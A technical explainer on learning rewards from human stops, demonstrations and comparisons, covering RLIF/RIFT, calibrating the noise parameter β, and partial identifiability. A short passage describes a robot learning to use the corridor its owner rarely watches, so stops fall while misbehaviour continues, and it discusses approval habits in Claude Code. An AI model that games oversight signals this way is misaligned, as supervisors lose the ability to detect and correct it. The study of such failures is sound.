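The stop rate falls if some policy would provoke fewer stops than the starting one. Mixing a small fraction η of that better policy into the starting policy lowers the stop rate in proportion to η, but increases the distance only in proportion to about η². For a small enough η, the mixture has a lower total than the starting policy, so training won't leave the starting policy unchanged.

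This guarantees fewer stops but not a higher return. In the rug example, when ω is very small, RIFT in effect removes the routes that the person stops and scales up the probabilities of the others. The table shows this for three starting policies.

| Starting policy | Chance of A, B, C, D | Return under H1 before | Chance of A, C after | Return under H1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually heads for the goal | 0.20, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.33 |
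| Random | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Usually stays put | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.06, 0.94 | 0.11 |

The timid robot has the best return before training and the worst afterwards. All three robots end with no stops. The stops provide no information about the goal, so that information has to come from the starting policy. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing among the policies that avoid stops can work for every reward, because whichever policy the rule picks, another is better under some reward.

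In their experiments, the researchers trained the starting policies to imitate demonstrations by an expert policy. RIFT beat RLIF in Lunar Lander and in simulated running and walking, with the largest gains when the supervisor was tolerant and the starting policy was good. It landed the spacecraft under the rule against descending too fast. When the researchers made the rule so strict that it forbade even the expert's descent, RIFT learned to come down more slowly, and sometimes to circle back for a second attempt. Results stayed close to the best when they varied ω by a factor of 10 to 100.

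They also built a case in which RIFT should fail by training a starting policy only to avoid stops, so it contained no other information about the task. This policy landed nearly half the time, and RIFT made no meaningful difference.

All these supervisors were simulated, so the experiments test the theory, not how real people stop robots. The comparison also gives RIFT an advantage, because it keeps using what it learned from the demonstrations throughout training. RIFT is best understood as a way to refine a demonstrated policy with stops, and it does not address what to do when nobody can provide a demonstration.

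### Late, mistaken and missing stops

Real supervisors react late, press the stop button by accident and look away. Pronovost and colleagues simulated each of these problems in Lunar Lander and measured how often the trained agents landed successfully.

| Problem | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62–0.66 | 0.99 |
| Stops come 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Stops come 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
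| 80% chance of a false alarm in each good run | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 99% chance of a false alarm in each good run | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Supervisor misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.20 | 0.95 |

A late stop penalizes the wrong action. In RLIF, stops are the robot's only learning signal, so a long enough delay severely damages learning. RIFT also uses the starting policy, which still supports sensible actions that happen to come just before a late stop.

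False alarms do more damage than missed stops because they end the run early, so the robot can't learn what would have happened next. A missed stop only weakens the average penalty. If each miss is independent, even a person who misses 99% of the bad steps has a 63% chance of catching a robot that misbehaves for 100 steps.

In practice, someone who is inattentive at one step is more likely to be inattentive at the next. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its software-writing agent approve 97% of the permission requests it shows them, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones people let through. But someone who has stopped reading the requests will miss several bad ones in a row.

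The worst case is when the owner's attention depends on where the robot is. Suppose a robot scrapes the wall equally often in two corridors, and its owner watches the first corridor 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. A robot penalized for stops will learn to use the second corridor. If it used the first one before, stops fall by 89%, but it scrapes the wall just as often.

The training code can cause a similar error. Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty for a stop to zero but let the algorithm treat a stopped run as finished. The policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Ending a run early removes any reward that would have followed, which acts as a penalty. They fixed this by having the algorithm count the estimated value of the next state, as though the run had continued.

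### Why a falling stop rate can mislead

A low stop rate is not enough to show that a robot has learned its task. In Luo and colleagues' pen task, the intervention rate fell as the robot improved, but the lander that avoids the ground and the robot in the unwatched corridor would also have low stop rates.

The rate can also fall for reasons outside the policy. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) added an automatic supervisor that detects stalled progress and steers the robot back. In tests on five real tasks, the supervisor took over much of the human work. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. A rival method in the same tests, which predicts failures and learns to recover from them, also reduced human control, to 24.6%, but its success rate was 77%. With 100 test runs per method, the drop from 81% could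 be chance, but there is no sign that the robot got better at the task under this method, even though it needed less help.

How often people interrupt a software agent depends on the supervisor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which people let it act without asking permission also rose with experience, from about 20% to over 40%. Beginners tended to check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and stepped in when necessary. The higher interruption rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent served experienced users worse, although they may also have given it harder tasks.

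Many of these interruptions weren't complaints. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 of them by apparent cause, and these were the most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The person wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
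| To change the requirements | 5% |

The second reason resembles the stalled progress that led people to take over from robot arms. The last three, which account for 19% of interruptions, are little or no evidence that the agent had just done something wrong. A fixed penalty for every interruption would penalize the agent even when people stopped it because it had already helped enough.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are easier to interpret. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic again used its own model to assess success, but it assessed task outcomes separately from the number of interventions, so an agent that avoided interruptions by doing nothing would have been counted as failing.

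## Setting the noise level for each type of feedback

Every observation model so far contains a number for how reliably people act on what they want. In most, this is the rationality coefficient, β, and in the hazard model λ has a similar role. The worked examples mostly set β to 1, as researchers often do, but using one value for every type of feedback is hard to justify. Steering a seven-jointed robot arm with a joystick takes practice, while almost anyone can watch two videos and pick the better one. The same person might have a β of 0.3 when demonstrating and 3 when comparing. A robot that uses one value for both will give the demonstrations too much weight or the comparisons too little.

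### What the answers alone can settle

It is hard to estimate both β and the reward weights from the same answers, because doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Near the rug, a person with the true weights, (2, −3), and β = 1 prefers route A to route B with probability 0.953, and so does a person with weights (4, −6) and β = 0.5. Collecting more comparisons would not show whether a person has strong preferences and answers carelessly or has weak preferences and answers carefully. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for agents that compete with each other.

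One solution is to follow Ghosal and colleagues' convention of scaling every reward so that its list of weights has length 1. H1 has length √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, so it becomes (0.55, −0.83), and a person who had β = 1 now has β = 3.6. A value of β from one paper therefore means little in another that scales its rewards differently. The convention doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels, but this doesn't matter for choosing a route, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best route unchanged.

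The relative noise of two types of feedback matters, and we can estimate it from the data. Suppose a person prefers A to B 20 times for every time they prefer B to A, but demonstrates A only 4.5 times as often as B. Under the trajectory model, the logarithm of each ratio equals β times the same gap in return. The logarithms are 3.0 and 1.5, so β is twice as high for comparisons as for demonstrations, whatever the gap is. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler et al., 2024) uses this idea to compare people. If several people share the same preferences, we can estimate the ratios between their rationality coefficients from their choices, without extra calibration data. Comparing types of feedback also requires the right choice set for each type. If the joystick makes route A difficult to demonstrate and the choice set doesn't account for this, the robot will mistake the difficulty for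 noise.

### Calibrating on a known reward

To measure β itself, somebody has to fix the reward. Ghosal and colleagues do this by telling people what to want. They give the person a reward function r′, ask for feedback as though it were the person's own, and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable. This is the β that maximises

Σ [β · G(c) − log Σ exp(β · G(c′))],

where the outer sum runs over the pieces of feedback, the inner sum runs over the options c′ available each time, and G is the return under r′. Only β is unknown, so the calculation is easy.

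For example, a person might compare 20 pairs whose returns differ by 1 and get 15 right. The best estimate is log(15/5), or about 1.1. Its standard error is about 0.5, so 20 such answers give only a rough value. For the same person, 20 pairs whose returns differ by 2 would reduce the standard error to about 0.4. If the person got all 20 right, the estimate would be infinite, and the robot would treat every later answer as certainly correct. The estimate therefore needs a prior or an upper limit.

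The same method works for λ. If people halt the robot after 39 out of 100 isolated mistakes, each with a loss of 1, then λ is −log(0.61), or about 0.5. But people in a test know they should be watching, so this value may be too high for someone who is cooking while the robot works.

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours and a goal in one corner. The reward assigned a number to each colour, and the robot considered 1,000 candidate rewards. For each type of feedback, the robot estimated β from four randomly chosen calibration rewards, with five queries each. It then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. The researchers scaled regret so that 0 means the robot did as well as if it had known the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than acting at random.

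When simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β led to nearly the same regret as the true β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. The average error in β was between 0.05 and 0.06 for each type of feedback. The default β of 1 did much worse when people were noisier than it implied. When people were more reliable than it implied, regret hardly changed, although the estimated weights were less accurate.

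A study with seven users, aged 21 to 58, tested the method on real mistakes. Each person gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, both split evenly across five rewards. To make the demonstrations difficult, the researchers ran the game at six steps per second and had the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each run had spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each reward as the test.

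| Source of the feedback | Did the fitted β do better than β = 1? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| The robot chose between the two | Yes | 0.0001 |

People made almost no mistakes in the comparisons, so a better β had little to correct. The improvement was largest when the robot chose what to ask for, because β also affects which type of feedback is most informative. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may be too low if the tests treated the trials as independent. The study shows that calibration helps when one type of feedback is hard to give, but it doesn't measure how noisy demonstrations usually are, since the researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult.

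It also leaves open whether people give feedback as reliably about their own wishes as about a reward shown on a screen. Following someone else's points table takes arithmetic, which might make people's feedback noisier than usual, but the display did much of the counting. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a reward to imagine may be difficult in many settings, and say they chose the method for its simplicity.

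### Why it is safer to assume too much noise

A robot that overestimates β gives too much weight to the person's mistakes. Suppose the person compares two trajectories whose true returns differ by 1 and picks the worse one. Under a rival reward function that reverses this difference, the same answer would be correct. The answer therefore favors the rival over the true reward by odds of e^β to 1, which is 1.6 to 1 at β = 0.5 and 148 to 1 at β = 5.

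With this rival, one right answer on a similar pair would cancel the mistake at any β. It takes more than one against a rival under which the person is indifferent. For example, suppose H1 is true and H2 is that the person doesn't care about the rug. Under H2, either answer about A and B has a probability of 0.5. The right answer has a probability of at most 1 under H1, so each right answer improves the odds of H1 by a factor of 2 at best. But the probability of a wrong answer under H1 can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no limit on how much one mistake can lower those odds.

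| Assumed β | Right answers needed to outweigh one mistake | Answers needed for odds of 100 to 1, if the person makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |

If the person is careful (β = 5) and the robot assumes β = 0.5, it needs three more answers to be equally sure. Assuming β = 5 when the true value is 0.5 is much worse. Such a person gets this question wrong 18% of the time, or about once for every 4.5 right answers, but the robot needs 21 right answers to offset each mistake. The more answers it collects, the surer it becomes that the person doesn't mind the rug.

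We can limit this damage if we assume, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people answer at random 10% of the time. Four right answers then outweigh one mistake even at β = 5. Kaufmann and colleagues list a constant error rate as an alternative to the rationality coefficient, but a model can include both.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β grows. A low β can also mislead the robot, even when the person never errs. The paper argues that it can't, because the true reward still fits best, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. Suppose avoiding the rug is worth 1 under the true reward and 3 under a rival. A careful person chooses A over B in either case. At an assumed β of 0.5, this choice has a probability of 0.62 under the true reward and 0.82 under the rival, so repeated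 answers push the robot towards an exaggerated dislike of the rug. At β = 5 the two probabilities are almost equal, at 0.993 and over 0.999. Underestimating β can therefore distort trade-offs between the rug and the goal, even though the robot still ranks A above B. When people make mistakes, underestimating β is still less risky than overestimating it.

Simulations by Baur and colleagues show that losses can be large when people are noisier than the model assumes. The scores below are for a single type of feedback, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores about 100.

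| Grid and type of feedback | Noise as assumed | More noise than assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff, comparisons | 59 | 47 |
| Cliff, demonstrations | 80 | 15 |
| Sparse reward, comparisons | 80 | 20 |
| Sparse reward, demonstrations | 95 | 10 |

Demonstrations suffered most, but the robot had only one demonstration and 64 comparisons, so no other demonstration could outweigh a bad one. The figures also exaggerate the effect of a wrong β, because Baur and colleagues made the feedback noisier and left the model unchanged. Some of the loss would have occurred even with the right β. Their simulations also show that a wrong noise setting for one type of feedback can matter less when the robot combines several types.

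### When the errors are not random

Boltzmann noise makes small mistakes more likely than large ones, but it doesn't skew choices consistently in one direction, as human error often does. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards. People drawn to extremes judged a run largely by its most rewarding moments. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, while pessimists, simulated with the same formula, underestimated it. Every simulated person also had Boltzmann noise with β = 1, so the default was correct apart from the bias.

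Fitting β reduced regret when demonstrators were short-sighted or drawn to extremes. When simulated demonstrators had both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a robot given the exact biases. Short-sighted choices look partly random to a robot that plans for the long run, and a lower β makes it rely on them less. Lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 also brought the results closer to those of the fitted β, while raising it to 5 made them worse. Avoiding an overestimate of β therefore seems to matter more than finding its exact value.

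Calibrating β didn't help when the person was optimistic. The best β varied from one reward to another, so a value from the calibration tasks didn't suit the new reward. When the bias was very strong, no candidate reward explained the behaviour well with any β. A lower β can make the robot less confident in an optimist's choices, but the robot still assumes that the person judged the odds correctly.

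Extreme short-sightedness caused a different failure, which would be harder to notice. The fitted β was stable across rewards and the model described the behaviour well, but the robot's regret was still much higher after calibration than when it knew the bias. People who hardly looked ahead behaved similarly whatever they wanted, so all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well. A model can therefore fit the feedback well even when the robot can't learn the reward from it.

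Some biases affect only one type of feedback. A person with false beliefs about how the robot moves will plan a bad demonstration, but can still compare two finished runs correctly. For short-sighted people, calibration helped with demonstrations and comparisons, but the improvement with stops was slight and not statistically significant.

If most people share a bias, no single β can correct it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested this with questions designed to trigger known errors of reasoning, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They used simulated comparisons, in which three out of four labels favoured the biased answer, to train a language model. The model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training and less than 2% of the time afterwards,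 whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. The value made little difference because changing β for all the labels mostly rescales the learned reward, and most of the labels still favour the biased answer.

Their remedy is to set β separately for each label. A second language model estimates D, the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and the method then uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))),

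where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. Since D depends on the answer the person chose, someone who avoids the trap keeps a high β even on a misleading question. With this change, the trained model answered correctly 67.6% of the time.

However, the method depends on the judge recognising the bias. For all 21 types of bias where the judge's accuracy exceeded 85%, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they pointed the wrong way, so much of the information about the right answers may have come from the judge and these examples rather than from the simulated people. If the judge were wrong about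 what people want, it would discount their honest answers.

### Estimating noise person by person

Several recent methods don't need a known reward. Baur and colleagues suggest putting priors on β, λ and the memory factor ρ and inferring them together with the reward. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, jointly estimate a person's utility function and the size of their errors from pairwise choices. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) first learns the product of β and the weights for each person, then estimates β from further preferences and divides it out. All these methods still need a prior, a convention or extra information to set the scale.

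Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict a person's reliability from facts about them, such as their age. Reliability is a fixed term plus a weighted sum of these facts. The fixed term sets the scale, since without it the algorithm could double the rewards, halve everyone's reliability and fit the data equally well. The algorithm alternately updates the reward and the reliability, holding the other constant each time. Each of these problems has a single minimum, but the joint problem may have several, so the algorithm is guaranteed to converge only if it starts close enough to the true values.

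Reliability can be negative in this model, meaning that the person tends to choose the worse answer. This helps identify careless or hostile labellers, but the model assumes that everybody shares one reward, so a person who wants something different will look unreliable. If their tastes are opposite to the majority's, the model will learn to reverse their answers.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes each labeller with a table of error probabilities instead of a β. The table gives the chance of each answer (the first response, the second or a tie) for each true preference, so it can represent someone who calls too many pairs a tie. The method estimates the tables and the true preferences together, starting from labels on which people disagree. It has the same difficulty with people whose preferences really differ.

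A separate estimate for each person also needs enough data from each. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied a related problem, in which 1,394 people rated language-model responses from 0 to 100 and used the scale differently. He fitted a slope and an offset to each person's ratings, then moved each estimate towards the average for the whole group. An individual estimate gets the weight

(variance between people) / (variance between people + variance of the estimate's error).

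The typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one fit for everyone, 23.7 with a separate fit for each person, and 23.3 when the separate fits were moved towards the average. Most of the improvement came from fitting people individually, but the adjustment takes almost no extra work. Adjusting β in the same way would also moderate the unreliable estimates from short calibration tests. In the earlier example, 20 answers gave an estimate of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.5. If β also varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, this estimate and the group average get equal weight, so a group average of 0.7 gives an adjusted estimate of 0.9.

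### A separate β for each feature

People may be careful about one part of a task and careless about another. Someone demonstrating how to carry a coffee cup may concentrate on keeping it upright and pay no attention to how close it passes to a laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore gives each feature its own β. Each weight then appears in the probability of a demonstration only as a product with its β, so the scale problem applies to each feature separately. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the demonstrations can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about the laptop from one who was too busy with the cup to think about it.

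Their robot looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations that account for it. It assumes a high β for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. These differences are small. They also combine the effects of the explanation and the new β values, which the researchers could justify only when they had told people which feature to focus on.

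*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies the same approach to comparisons. The robot asks the person to focus on certain features and sets β to zero for all the others. In a user study, these instructions significantly improved the learned rewards. But the likelihood is correct only if people follow the instructions. Suppose the robot near the rug asks the person to compare B, which crosses the rug to the goal, with C, which stays put, and to consider only the goal. A person with the true reward, H1, will usually choose B if they comply. If they can't ignore the rug, they will choose C 73% of the time at β = 1, and the robot will take that choice as evidence that they don't want the goal reached.

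## What remains undetermined with unlimited feedback of one type

A robot can be unsure about the reward because it has too little feedback, or because several rewards would fit equally well however much feedback of that type it collected. In the second case, the true reward is only partially identifiable. Near the rug, for example, no number of "A over B" answers can separate H1 from H3.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions each type of feedback can never distinguish. The results describe the best case, because they assume infinite data and a robot whose model of the person is exactly right.

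### Potential shaping

Two quite different reward functions can give every complete run the same total. Suppose the robot reaches the goal in two steps, either through the hall or across the rug.

| Step | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to goal | 2 | 2 |
| Start to rug | −3 | 1 |
| Rug to goal | 2 | −2 |
| Total through the hall | 2 | 2 |
| Total across the rug | −1 | −1 |

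The rival reward function adds reward when the robot steps onto the rug and subtracts the same amount when it goes on to the goal. Both functions therefore give each complete run the same total, so a person who judges only complete runs can't reveal which function they have in mind.

The general method for constructing such rivals is called potential shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which must be 0 in any state that ends the task. The new reward for a step from s to s′ is

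r′ = r + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Entering a state adds its potential to the return and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so the potentials of all intermediate states cancel. Over n steps, the return changes by γⁿ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The last-state term is zero once the task is over, and in an endless run discounting shrinks it to zero. In the table, γ = 1, and the potential is 4 for the rug and 0 for every other state.

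Shaping changes a complete run's total reward by an amount that depends only on the first state's potential, so complete runs from the same starting state keep their order. It also shifts the values of all actions in any one state equally, so the best policy doesn't change. Nor does shaping change the stop-or-continue model's predictions if the model pads the halted run indefinitely, because the halted and planned runs start in the same state.

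Baur and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulated grid, where comparisons sometimes led to high estimated rewards for intermediate states that the runs often passed through but that weren't the best ones. With finite data there could be other causes, but shaping means that such an error can remain after any number of answers about complete runs.

### What each type of feedback leaves open

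The table summarises what Skalse and colleagues prove when β is known. Every type of feedback also leaves undetermined the reward for steps that can't happen, and demonstrations and feedback on complete runs don't directly constrain the reward for steps that the robot can never reach.

| Unlimited feedback | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations without mistakes | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
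| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing further |
| Noise-free comparisons of complete runs | At least shaping of the same kind, and the scale of the reward |
| Noise-free comparisons of clips | At least the scale and, in some tasks, everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero |

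Of the three types of feedback, perfect demonstrations leave the reward least determined. Whatever values we assign to the states, we can choose rewards under which the demonstrated actions achieve those values and every other action falls short by any amount. The demonstrations therefore show which action is best, but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues assume that when several actions are equally good, the person sometimes takes each of them. This at least rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which was a problem for Ng and Russell. In states the person never visits, the reward can be almost anything that doesn't make it worthwhile to leave the demonstrated path.

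Noisy demonstrations are more informative, but *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that a reward that depends only on the state and the action is identifiable only up to shaping, however rich the data. This result is the same for the optimal Q and the soft Q.

If the reward can also depend on the outcome of an action, demonstrations reveal only its average over outcomes. The earlier gamble pays +4 or −4 with equal odds. A person who valued winning at −4 and losing at +4 would gamble exactly as often, because the average is 0 either way. If the chance of winning then rises to 75%, the gamble is worth 2 under the true reward and −2 under the reversed one. Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, because whatever new average is chosen for each action whose odds have changed, some reward fits all the old demonstrations and gives that average.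 A comparison between a won gamble and a lost one would distinguish the true reward from the reversed one.

Noisy comparisons of clips can recover the whole reward because they can isolate a single step. The proof uses comparisons between a one-step clip and an empty clip, where how often the person prefers the one-step clip determines the reward for that step. Practical systems rarely use such comparisons, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step.

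### Why noise reveals the strength of a preference

Under the Boltzmann model, a person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. Mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, so their frequency indicates how much is at stake.

Suppose the robot near the rug asks people to choose between staying put (C) and crossing the rug to the goal (B). One person has the true weights, (2, −3), and another has (2, −5). If neither ever errs, both always choose C, and the robot can't tell them apart. At β = 1, the first chooses C 73% of the time and the second 95%. The robot can invert the formula to find the difference in return:

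G(C) − G(B) = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the share of answers in favour of C. This gives 1 for the first person and 3 for the second. If β is unknown, the robot can still compare two such differences and find the ratio between the weights.

The argument works only if each choice comes up often enough to estimate its frequency. For someone with β = 20, a reward difference of 1 produces one mistake in about 500 million answers, so in practice the robot learns only the order. The robot also learns only the order if the person presses the wrong key 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward.

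Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that choice frequencies measure importance at all. Nearly everybody prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally valuable. They also point out that datasets for language models usually contain only one judgment per pair, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency. This objection is weaker when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, because many different pairs then provide evidence about the same weights.

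An alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for an improvement. In one study, five people gave over 25,000 such answers and reported that each took only about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. Some of that advantage is expected, because the first model was trained on the kind of number it had to predict. But the amounts were also more tightly bunched than the Bradley–Terry model implies, which is some evidence against using its formula to infer how strongly people prefer one option to another.

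### The rug example as shares of directions

The three candidates H1, H2 and H3 were convenient for Bayes' rule, but they leave out many other rewards that would fit. Let g be the weight on the goal and r the weight on the rug, where each can take any value. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the best route, so only the direction of (g, r) matters. If g points east and r points north, the true reward, (2, −3), points between south-east and south.

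If the person never errs, each type of feedback eliminates some directions:

| Unlimited feedback | Directions that remain | Share of the compass |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of A | g ≥ 0 and r ≤ 0 (east to south) | 1/4 |
| Stops of B and D | r ≤ 0 and g + r ≤ 0 (south-east to west) | 3/8 |
| Stops of B and D, with A allowed to finish | g ≥ 0 and g + r ≤ 0 (south-east to south) | 1/8 |
| All comparisons | g ≥ 0 and g + r ≤ 0 (south-east to south) | 1/8 |

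Demonstrations of A don't show whether the goal or the rug matters more to the person. That depends on how they rank B and C, neither of which they would ever demonstrate. A comparison between B and C halves the region of reward functions that fit the demonstrations.

The stops show that crossing the rug is bad enough to outweigh the goal. They don't show whether the person wants the goal reached at all, and two thirds of the remaining directions have a negative goal weight. Letting A finish without a stop rules these out. This narrows the region more than any number of further stops could, and leaves the same region as comparisons do.

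With Boltzmann noise, the regions shrink to a single direction for all three types of feedback. How often the person gives each of the four demonstrations determines the ratio of g to r. How often they stop B and D also determines it, provided the robot counts the runs they don't stop as well.

### When the ambiguity matters

Whether a leftover region is harmless depends on the robot's task. In the original room, the robot should take route A. In a second room, a sofa blocks the way round, and the robot should stay put. In a third, the sofa leaves a narrow gap, and a robot that squeezes through skids onto the rug half the time. The expected reward for going through the gap is g + r/2, which is 0.5 under the true reward, so the robot should go through. The table gives the share of the remaining directions that lead to the right choice in each room.

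| Feedback, without mistakes | Open room | Sofa blocks the way | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of A | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Stops of B and D | 33% | 100% | 14% |
| All comparisons | 100% | 100% | 41% |

Demonstrations are enough for the room where the person gave them, and comparisons are enough for any choice between the four known runs. Neither is enough for the gap, because the order of the finished runs doesn't show whether an even chance of A or B is better than C. Demonstrations score higher than comparisons at the gap only by luck, because the extra reward functions they leave open put too little weight on the rug and happen to favour taking the risk.

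Skalse and colleagues find that demonstrations and noisy comparisons are each enough to identify the best policy in the environment where they were collected, but noise-free comparisons are not always enough when outcomes depend on chance.

The problem with noise-free comparisons partly depends on what people judge. Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare clips by regret, unlimited answers identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, even if nobody makes mistakes. They also prove that there is no such guarantee if people compare the rewards inside each clip. In the third room, a person who judges by regret prefers a clip of the robot trying the gap and skidding to a clip of it standing still, because trying was the better decision. The robot can't learn that from the order of finished runs.

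Potential shaping is harmless in a fixed environment, and it stays harmless in a new one if the robot scores each step by where it leads. It can do damage if the robot scores the action instead. For example, the rival reward described earlier gives 1 for the step from the start to the rug, and the robot might store this as a reward for moving right. If somebody then pushes a sofa against the edge of the rug, the robot can keep bumping into the sofa without going anywhere and receive 1 each time. The true reward, stored in the same way, would give −3 for each attempt. Both rewards explained the person's behaviour equally well before the sofa moved.

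Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put a number on the danger. Most algorithms pick one reward from the feasible region and act as though it were true, without estimating what this could cost. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option x that minimises the worst possible loss,

max L(r, x) over every reward r in the feasible region,

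where L(r, x) is what the robot would lose by choosing x if r were the true reward. They call the resulting minimum the uninformativeness of the feedback for that task.

After demonstrations of A, with weights scaled to length 1, the worst loss in the blocked room is 1 whether the robot crosses the rug or stays put. Choosing between the two by coin toss reduces the worst average loss to 0.5. Few owners would want the robot to decide this way, but the worst average loss is useful as a warning. It is 0 in the open room, so the same demonstrations are safe to use there, and it is also 0 in the blocked room once the robot has all the comparisons.

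### Do comparisons always settle the most?

Larian and colleagues state three propositions about unlimited, noise-free feedback when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The region that comparisons leave is strictly smaller than the one left by demonstrations, by corrections or by stops. (In their simulations with only a few pieces of feedback, demonstrations did best.)

Without noise, every demonstration, correction or stop amounts to one or more comparisons between particular runs. Someone who can compare any two runs can therefore supply all the same constraints, and perhaps more. The rug example is consistent with this, since the figures are 1/8 for comparisons, 1/4 for demonstrations and 3/8 for stops.

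Larian and colleagues add a lemma that the constraint from a stop can involve only features that occur on the stopped run. Stopping route D gives information about the rug but not about a puddle in another corner, whereas a comparison between D and a run through the puddle would involve both. However, the lemma applies to one stop at a time. Stops on many different runs can together cover every feature, so the lemma doesn't prove that stops as a whole leave more undetermined than comparisons do. In the rug room, stops already cover both features, but they lack evidence from the runs that the person doesn't stop.

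The propositions also depend on conditions that are easy to miss:

- The formula printed for stops has no condition that the true reward favours halting. It includes a constraint for every run at every moment, as though the person had also stopped route A. In the rug room that would imply g ≤ 0 and eliminate the true reward, so the region for comparisons would no longer fit inside the region for stops. The printed formula for corrections has the same gap, since either of two runs can count as the correction of the other.
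- The word "strictly" rests on an assumption that some comparison adds information the other type doesn't already imply, which is almost the conclusion itself. It fails in the rug room if the robot also learns from silence, because stops and comparisons then leave the same 1/8.
- The result for demonstrations requires outcomes that don't depend on chance. In the room with the narrow gap, a person who demonstrates squeezing through shows that g + r/2 ≥ 0, and no noise-free comparison of finished runs could show this.

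The first gap is easily closed by counting only stops that the person prefers to continuing, as *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, an earlier workshop paper by Larian, Belsare and colleagues, does. Every stop is then a valid comparison, and the inclusion holds. The workshop paper also approximated unlimited feedback in a grid of six squares, using three million random runs. Comparisons left the smallest region of possible rewards, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. All four regions contained the true reward.

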